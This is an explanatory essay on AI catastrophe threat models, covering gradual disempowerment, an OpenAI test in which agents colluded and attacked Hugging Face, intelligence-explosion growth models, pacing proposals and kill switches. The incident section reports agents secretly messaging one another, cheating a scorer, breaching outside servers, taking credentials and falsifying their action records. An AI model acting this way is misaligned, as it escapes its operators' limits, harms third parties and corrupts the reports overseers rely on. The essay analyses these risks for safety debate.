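Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described *gradual disempowerment* in a 2025 paper of that name. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises the idea as several social systems each moving away from human influence, with the risk arising from how they interact. The argument is that institutions have a reason to serve human interests because they need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI does the work more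 cheaply, that reason weakens.

A change in one institution can then push the others in the same direction. A company that earns its money with few employees can spend some of it on lobbying, and a government that taxes such companies has less need to please voters. People as a whole could lose influence this way even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so solving misalignment would not be enough to prevent it.

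Early evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite research from the United States and Denmark that found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and overall employment. Several other studies found fewer jobs for people starting out in the most exposed occupations. Economists disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than humans. The gradual disempowerment threat model depends heavily on the assumption that it will.

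One objection is that people's political power doesn't come only from their work. Retired people do little paid work, and democratic governments still court them. A defender of the theory could answer that pensioners live in countries that depend on millions of other workers, and that governments living on oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, but its democratic institutions were already strong. If the comparison holds, much depends on the institutions a country has before AI replaces its workers, and on whether people use their votes while those votes still influence the government.

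The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, AI contributes to many separate harms, including manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and economic disruption. Each harm reduces a society's ability to cope with the others, until the society collapses after a shock that a healthier one would have survived. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, does not require a collapse, and a country could grow richer while it happens.

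Both threats would take years to develop, and neither requires a single adversary, though those who profit from the changes may resist reform. People can see the separate trends but disagree about what they mean. Accumulative risk is particularly hard to test because almost any social problem can count as a contribution to it. Making a prediction would require a threshold for how much damage is too much. The theory also needs an explanation of why smaller shocks would wear a society down when they sometimes lead to repairs, as serious accidents have often led to safety laws.

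The table summarises the answers to the six questions. The speeds are rough, since few of these accounts give dates.

| Threat model | What starts it | Speed | Where the system runs | Adversary | Visible in time? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | An attacker | Hours to weeks | An AI company's servers or the attacker's | A person | Sometimes | Mostly, except for leaked data and deaths |
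| Biological misuse | An attacker | Months of preparation, then days or weeks | Matters little once the attacker has the advice | A person | Purchases may be | Not after release |
| Sudden loss of control | A capable, misaligned model | Hidden build-up, then hours or weeks | The developer's servers, then perhaps elsewhere | The AI system | Perhaps not, if the model recognises tests | Barely or not at all |
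| Many small failures | Routine use of unreliable agents | Months to years | Many companies at once | Usually none | Single failures are, the total may not be | Yes at first, later doubtful |
| Competition | Fear of falling behind | Months to years, or hours in a military crisis | Wherever rivals build or use AI | Rivals, who might agree to a truce | Releases are, skipped tests are not | Policies are, a war is not |
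| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions replacing people with AI | Years to decades | Throughout the economy and government | None needed | Trends are, but their meaning is disputed | Harder as people lose influence |
| Accumulative risk | Many separate harms | Years, then a quick collapse | Many places | None needed | The parts are, the total may not be | The parts are, a collapse is not |

### How widely researchers hold these views

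Cyber misuse is the most widely accepted threat because companies and governments have documented it. Researchers disagree much more about loss of control, but it is now an established subject of study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate section on loss-of-control risk assessment, so its contributors consider the risk worth measuring, though not necessarily likely.

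The slower threats are less prominent. Bengio and colleagues separate *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from *passive* loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily. Their chapter on loss of control covers the active kind and mentions the passive kind only in a footnote, although other chapters discuss jobs and human autonomy. The writing group knew the arguments about slower threats, since Douglas and Kasirzadeh were both members.

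Surveys of researchers cover the size of the danger more often than its cause. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers in the survey saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The range is probably wide because the survey included several differently worded questions about extinction.

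These numbers are three years old, and AI has changed a lot since. They also depend on who answers. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, the median answer before the event was about 50%. People who attend an event on AI risk are more likely to worry about it, and the organisers also changed the wording and the answer options.

The bigger difficulty for choosing safeguards is that the question covers every route to disaster. Two researchers can both answer 5% but want quite different precautions because one fears engineered viruses and the other a misaligned model. Estimates by prominent individuals have the same problem. Anthropic's Dario Amodei once put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%, a figure that combined faults in the model with the conduct of people, organisations and states.

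One recent poll asked about causes, but its respondents were language models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the question from the 2023 survey to 241 models from 33 developers. Their median estimate was 10%, and almost all of them named loss of control as the most likely cause. The models agreed with one another far more than human experts do. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because models learn from much the same text. It may better reflect which threat model people write about most.

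### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It gave tens of thousands of agents a set of tasks called ExploitGym, intending each agent to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another came from those 198.

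OpenAI allowed outside researchers to study what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, divided up work and helped one another cheat. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on its servers and took credentials and some private data. About 95% of the agents were instances of a research model that OpenAI, according to its technical report, had never intended to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

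The agents' motive for the attack was to hide their cheating from an automated scorer. They had already found a way to work out the answers by cheating, but they had read about ExploitGym online and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. An AI classifier found that, among 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest, 97 had written about wanting access to the scorer or information about it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

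Many agents wrote that the attack lay outside their task, and a few refused to join. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some agents learned to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small tests of this. In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer. They found only rare, weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people.

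The incident supports the loss-of-control threat model more than any other, and all three conditions that Bengio and colleagues describe were present. The agents had the ability, they used it against their operators' intentions, and their environment gave them the opportunity. OpenAI had not applied the monitoring and other protections that it uses for its public products. When it reran the exercises with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. That suggests the environment mattered a lot, though a hundredfold reduction can still leave some failures when a company runs tens of thousands of agents.

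It also made parts of the February review obsolete. Bengio and colleagues had written that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described one. There is now also an example of large-scale collusion between agents, which makes the route through many small failures more plausible. An agent left the first note for others on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access later that month. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand what the messages meant. They had the message store rebuilt and restarted the tests, and the agents were soon exchanging messages again.

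The evidence for a sudden takeover is much weaker. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but they appear to have been pursuing a test score rather than lasting power. OpenAI doesn't report that they copied any model's weights to outside computers. Once the company understood what was happening, it stopped the tests and took the research model out of use. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" that shows loss of control is possible. It was not a loss of control by the stricter definition, because people regained control with tolerable losses.

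Most of the damage was reversible. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models. But some agents had copied private test data into a public dataset, and nobody can be sure who saw it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the claim shows only that the system can detect the same kind of incident again.

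The incident is weaker evidence about the other threats. It had nothing to do with biology. It shows that AI could help human attackers a great deal, but no human directed this attack. Neither account blames competition for the missing protections. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost, so a company in fierce competition can evidently slow down after a scare. The investigation itself shows a slight hint of over-reliance on AI. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them.

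OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. The investigation focused on the week of the attack, excluded the later break-in at OpenAI and did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Commenters on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to these limits and to OpenAI's right to remove confidential material. The investigators reply that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Given the limits, their finding that the agents rarely tried to hide from people is good evidence about that week but much weaker evidence about how the agents behaved before and after it.

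According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later. Until then, an attack by a criminal using AI and an attack by agents nobody had directed would have looked much the same to Hugging Face.

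## Runaway growth and limits on speed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for AI companies to slow down: the attack on Hugging Face and recursive self-improvement. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it had become better at building the next generation of AI. People who fear where this leads often picture a chain reaction, an image older than the term "artificial intelligence".

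### From the atomic pile to the intelligence explosion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile, or nuclear reactor, to answer the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. When a neutron enters a small pile from outside, it causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds resemble the small pile, producing on average less than one new idea for each idea they receive, while a few turn a single idea into a whole theory. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be super-critical?" He was asking about originality, and he treated runaway growth as desirable.

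In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. The better machine could then design one better still, and Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

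Good's argument leaves out how large each improvement would be and how long it would take, so it doesn't justify the word "explosion". If each improvement were half as large as the one before, the improvements would never stop, but together they would add up to only twice the first.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a Chicago squash court in December 1942. He drew two lessons. Physicists had worked slowly for years on a reaction that was itself very fast, so the pace of AI research is a poor guide to the pace of an AI that improves itself. A tiny difference can also determine whether the process dies out or runs away. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further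 improvements, the process dies out, but at 1.0006 it grows without limit.

The second figure came from Fermi's pile. Nobody had measured a corresponding figure for AI.

### How a chain reaction grows

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some escape or get absorbed, and others split further nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one split that cause another. If a reaction starts with N₀ neutrons, it has N₀ × kⁿ after n generations. After 50 generations, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about five if k is 0.9 but grow to about 117,000 if k is 1.1. At the threshold, k = 1, the number stays constant.

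If every neutron appeared immediately at fission, a generation in a graphite pile like Fermi's would last about a thousandth of a second. At k = 1.0006, the number of neutrons would double about every 1,155 generations, or little more than a second, which is too fast for an operator to manage comfortably by hand. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear late, because they come from fragments that take seconds or even a minute to decay. These late neutrons stretch the average generation to about a tenth of a second and the doubling time to about two minutes. That gives someone time to lower k by pushing in a control rod, which absorbs neutrons.

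This works only while k stays below about 1.0065, where the reaction still needs the delayed neutrons to continue. Above that, the prompt neutrons alone can sustain it.

Reactors are therefore controllable both because operators can adjust k and because the chain reaction has a naturally slow step. People tend to leave out the second reason when they apply the reactor metaphor to AI, although much of the debate about an intelligence explosion is over whether AI research has a slow step too.

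### A model of self-improving software

Economists have a standard equation for research that researchers now apply to AI. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let L be the amount of research work. Then, in suitable units:

dA/dt = A^φ × L^λ

The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects later progress. It is negative if the easy discoveries are made first, leaving harder ones, and positive if discoveries mostly help with later ones.

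Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software then does more research work, so L rises in step with A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = A^(φ+λ). Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(φ+λ−1), which rises over time if φ + λ is more than 1. When φ is below 1, this condition is equivalent to r = λ/(1−φ) being above 1. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles.

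With λ = 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 3 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | About 27 years |

Ten doublings is a thousandfold improvement. At r = 1.2 the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years, so it must fail before then, because software can only become so efficient.

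The threshold of 1 means different things for r and k, although people often treat r as AI's version of k. A reaction with k below 1 dies out, but software with r below 1 keeps improving at a falling percentage rate. A reaction with k fixed above 1 doubles at regular intervals, as software does when r is exactly 1. When r is above 1, software's doublings get closer together, which doesn't happen in a reactor with a constant k. The comparison therefore understates the danger at both low and high values of r.

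### Estimates and bottlenecks

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and more than 1 for computer vision.

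These figures are shaky because companies have added researchers and computing power at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two produced the progress. Better statistics may not solve this problem. An automated research staff would multiply the number of researchers without adding computing power. If computing power produced most of the past progress, estimates that credit the researchers are too high.

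Sceptics of an intelligence explosion argue that experiments limit how fast AI research can go. Both human and AI researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and training takes chips and time. If waiting for experiments takes up a fifth of the research process and AI does everything else instantly, research becomes only five times faster. Opponents answer that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that a good researcher can learn from small experiments or pick better ones. The sceptics can reply that some ideas work in a small model but fail in a large one.

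In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used a decade of data from four AI companies to estimate how easily research labour can substitute for computing power. In their first model, it could substitute quite easily. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, it could hardly substitute at all. Whether computing power would limit runaway growth therefore depends on how many experiments have to be as big as the latest models.

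If sceptics of runaway growth are right, the time needed to run experiments would slow AI progress much as delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction in a reactor. But nobody can speed up the decay of the fission fragments that release those neutrons, while AI companies spend enormous sums on chips to get experimental results sooner.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures that the company had previously kept private in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). His measure applies to *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next *token*, or fragment of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and it does the same for every other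 token in a text. The *loss*, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and a lower loss is better.

OpenAI measures its models' prediction loss on its own unpublished code. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The geometric average of the probability given to the correct token was 37%, 40% and 47% respectively. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that average is about 50%. He also wrote that an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The avalanche is another runaway metaphor, but it includes no means of control comparable to a reactor's control rods.

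*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's scores, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

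The comparison partly reflects how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later stages of training made OpenAI's models much better. The company may have returned to a neglected method and found easy gains. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which affects the score, and it tested the models on a small amount of code. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the bend in the curve comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, and a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 does look too large for a measurement quirk. Still, two straight lines describe a jump from one steady speed to another. In a runaway, the speed would have to keep rising, and less than a year of data is too little to show that.

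METR found more direct evidence at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

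That is fairly good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that r is above 1. The growth model describes research that AI does entirely by itself. While people still do part of the work, handing more of it to AI raises the pace whatever r is. With r at 0.7, a company could see its progress double as it automates, and then growth would slow down once nothing remained to hand over. The first year or two would look much the same as if r were above 1.

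METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer can check. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they reject the assumption that this must end in superintelligence. They also argue that people and organisations, which change slowly, will set the pace of AI's effects on society, so they emphasise institutional reform and society's resilience more than the runaway image would suggest.

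If they are right, the pace of adoption also limits how quickly AI can change society. Hospitals and courts take time to reorganise around a better model. But this delay protects people only from effects that depend on adoption. The Hugging Face attack needed no customers, since most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is also less reassuring for AI research than for most work, because much of AI research consists of raising a measurable score.

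### Amodei's speed limit

The runaway metaphor favours particular safeguards. If a process has a threshold, it needs a limit set below that threshold and a tripwire to warn that the limit is near, and if it gathers speed, it needs something to slow it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law for frontier AI companies with both kinds of safeguard, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". In *AI*, Parekh (2026) illustrated a summary of the essay with a cartoon of Amodei lowering control rods into a loop of automated research.

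Amodei defines "full" recursive self-improvement as models building their successors, which build theirs, without human intervention or understanding. He writes that AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon. AI companies have for years done things at the other end of a long spectrum, such as having a model write code that filters data. He proposes drawing a line between the two with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the period.

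Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts the 14 days with the longer period Amodei recommends, and presents the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up.

Amodei's rule works most like the delayed neutrons in a reactor. Control rods lower k, the gain from each generation. A waiting period leaves that gain unchanged but makes each generation take longer, so its effect depends on how fast the loop already runs. If a company takes 90 days to go from one model to the next, a 14-day wait slows it by about 13%. If AI cut the cycle to two days, the same wait would make it eight times slower. The rule would therefore slow development only a little now, and would slow it most in the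 situation it is meant for. The 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and the longer waiting period would allow at most four to six.

Staff and older models would continue the research during the wait, although those sums assume it stops. Only the newest model would be off limits, and Parekh notes that Anthropic can still use it for safety and security work. That exception is sensible, but a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant, so somebody has to decide which purpose an experiment serves. A company could also present a large advance as several small ones, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. The rule covers only research that improves future models, so it would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test.

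Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the whole approach is hopeless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he pictures a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. He had taken Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow down to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He calculates that if six more generations lead to an AI that nobody can stop, six such waits would delay it by 84 days.

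Häggström admits that the image is loaded, but it clarifies the disagreement. If the fog never lifts, driving slower only postpones the fall. Slowing down makes sense if it lets the driver see further, and Amodei believes it would. He argues that when people proposed a pause in 2023, the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can study those faults directly, and he thinks another year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

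Anthropic's own delay is a small test of whether companies use the time well. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company shift staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. That is real work, but the total doesn't show how many of the issues mattered, and fixing security holes is better understood than aligning a model. The delay also lasts weeks, while the benefit Amodei describes would take a year or two. He isn't willing to stop alone, partly because he expects authoritarian states would build the technology first.

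### OpenAI's capability limits

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different approach, which would limit how capable superintelligent AI may be relative to people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Companies would pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

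OpenAI's limit restricts the level AI can reach, whereas Amodei's waiting period restricts how soon one step can follow another. A company could reach OpenAI's limit as fast as it liked, but the limit would hold until the safeguards were ready, while a waiting period ends on schedule. Amodei's proposed law could include both kinds of restriction, since Parekh's summary also lists capability thresholds that would block training.

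OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick, which is also the measure in Pachocki's essay. Pachocki had proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. The limits are tied to a problem he expects, that current methods of checking models will get worse as the models improve.

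Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied with his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists them. Loss misses what a model learns in *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which developers reward good results. Companies can shift the number by changing how they train or test. And a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The summary gives these figures for four OpenAI models, with Anthropic's index in the last column:

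| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's own index. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but bias is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning is also plausible, given that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a high score.

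Pachocki had anticipated part of this. He listed progress outside pretraining as a weakness of his proposal and wanted limits that also used "other measurements". Kaplan's figures therefore rule out perplexity only as the sole measure, and no one at OpenAI had quite proposed using it alone.

A more technical problem is that companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the loss even when predictions are equally good. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of one quarter. If the word is a single token, the loss is 1.39. If it is two tokens, each given a probability of one half, the average loss per token is 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit that ignored this difference would restrict Anthropic sooner. Measuring loss per character of a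 shared text would solve most of this problem.

Cheating is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite, which is the worst possible score. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company might find subtler ones, or change its training for honest reasons that also distort the score.

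Larsen and colleagues also describe an *overhang*, in which researchers at a company that has reached the limit can keep discovering better algorithms and save them for later. If the limit rises, the company breaks it, or a spy steals the discoveries, progress could catch up very quickly. The reactor comparison is misleading here because unused ideas still work later, whereas neutrons absorbed by a control rod are gone. The same applies to Amodei's waiting period, though on a smaller scale. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit with a reasonable outside referee, because the delay would be useful even if some of the progress were made up later.

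Another problem is that Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but no perplexity score corresponds to human ability in general. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were already worse than small language models at predicting the next token. By that measure, AI passed human ability years ago, before it could do most office work.

### What plays the part of k, and who can read the gauge

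The closest equivalent to k for AI would be the number of further improvements that each improvement produces through AI's own work. None of the published numbers measures this. Loss measures how good a model is, as a power reading measures a reactor's current output, and METR's figure measures how fast models improve.

Fermi's team could estimate k before the pile reached the threshold. Uranium gives off a few stray neutrons by itself, and a pile with k below 1 multiplies them by 1/(1−k), which is 2 at k = 0.5, 5 at k = 0.8 and 10 at k = 0.9. As the team added layers, they used the rising neutron count to predict which layer would make the pile critical.

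Something similar might be possible for AI, with human researchers as the source of stray neutrons. If Anthropic's doubled pace came entirely from AI feeding back into research, the same formula would put k at about 0.5, well short of a runaway. This is a rough illustration, since METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, not all of it, and every new model could change k. But it suggests that a pace five or ten times the old one would be a much stronger warning than a doubling.

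Such a calculation requires knowing how much of the research AI is doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The share is a better candidate for k than perplexity, but it is harder to define, because a model that writes 90% of the code may be responsible for far less than 90% of the progress.

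The physicists in the room with Fermi could hear his counters click, but AI companies measure their progress in private. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can't compare the two scales, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes. METR had evaluators working inside Anthropic, which gave it far better access than the public has. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable for anyone who wants AI to slow down, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's reading of the evidence.

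Small differences in wording can matter here. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, described it as more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

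Tripwires have the same weakness. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for the automation of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If the company and its reviewer can disagree about this months later, even with the internal data, the threshold is too vague to trigger safeguards automatically.

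Even with an honest and public gauge, someone would still have to decide where to draw the line. Fermi knew from physics that the danger began just above k = 1. For AI, Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's reaction to OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki himself says he doesn't know what will emerge between 0.70 and 0.68. Developers could all agree to stop at 0.70, keep their word, and find that the ability they were worried about had already appeared at 0.72.

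## The runaway machine and the kill switch

A kill switch is meant to stop an AI system that is already misbehaving, whereas the speed limits that Amodei and others propose are for AI development that people still direct. The idea borrows from the factory cut-off, the circuit breaker that halts trading when a stock market falls sharply, and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, which engineers call a scram. In a scram, operators or automatic systems send all the control rods that normally regulate the reactor into the core at once, and the chain reaction dies out within seconds.

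Kill switches depend on conditions that AI may not meet. There must be a single machine in a known place, an operator must notice trouble in time, and the machine must do nothing to avoid being stopped.

### Three emergency stops

A factory cut-off switch stops the power to a line of machines. The machines are in one building, a worker can see when someone's sleeve is caught in a roller, and a stopped roller is harmless.

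Sensors trigger a scram when a reading passes a set level, so no one has to notice the problem first. But a stopped reactor is not yet safe, because its fission fragments continue to decay and, just after shutdown, give off about 6% or 7% of full power as heat. At Fukushima in March 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the cooling, and three cores melted.

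The stock market is the closest of the three to AI, because it has many participants in many places who react to the rules. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, do so again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. Every exchange has to follow the same rule, or sellers would move to one that stayed open. China tried a similar system in January 2016 with thresholds of 5% and 7%. Many analysts thought that traders who saw the first halt rushed to sell before the second. The second threshold ended trading early on two of the first four days, and regulators then dropped the system. So even trading halts, one of the standard models for a kill switch, can fail because traders react to them.

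### One machine in a known place

A model that runs on its developer's servers comes close to meeting the first two conditions. The developer may run thousands of copies, but it knows where they are and controls the software that sends them work. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall for the *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far, and OpenAI did end the Hugging Face attack by stopping its own tests.

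Other experts in the article dislike the image of a switch. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute calls it reductive, given how many technologies depend on one another. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, prefers to speak of an "ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. The difference matters wherever people rely on a model. A hospital that uses one to schedule operations needs a backup before anyone shuts it off, because the operations will still have to be scheduled, much as decay heat still has to be removed after a scram.

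Both conditions fail once someone else has the weights, because the developer's switch does nothing to a copy on other people's chips. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if it didn't arrive. By withholding the message, the authorities could stop the copy without having to find it.

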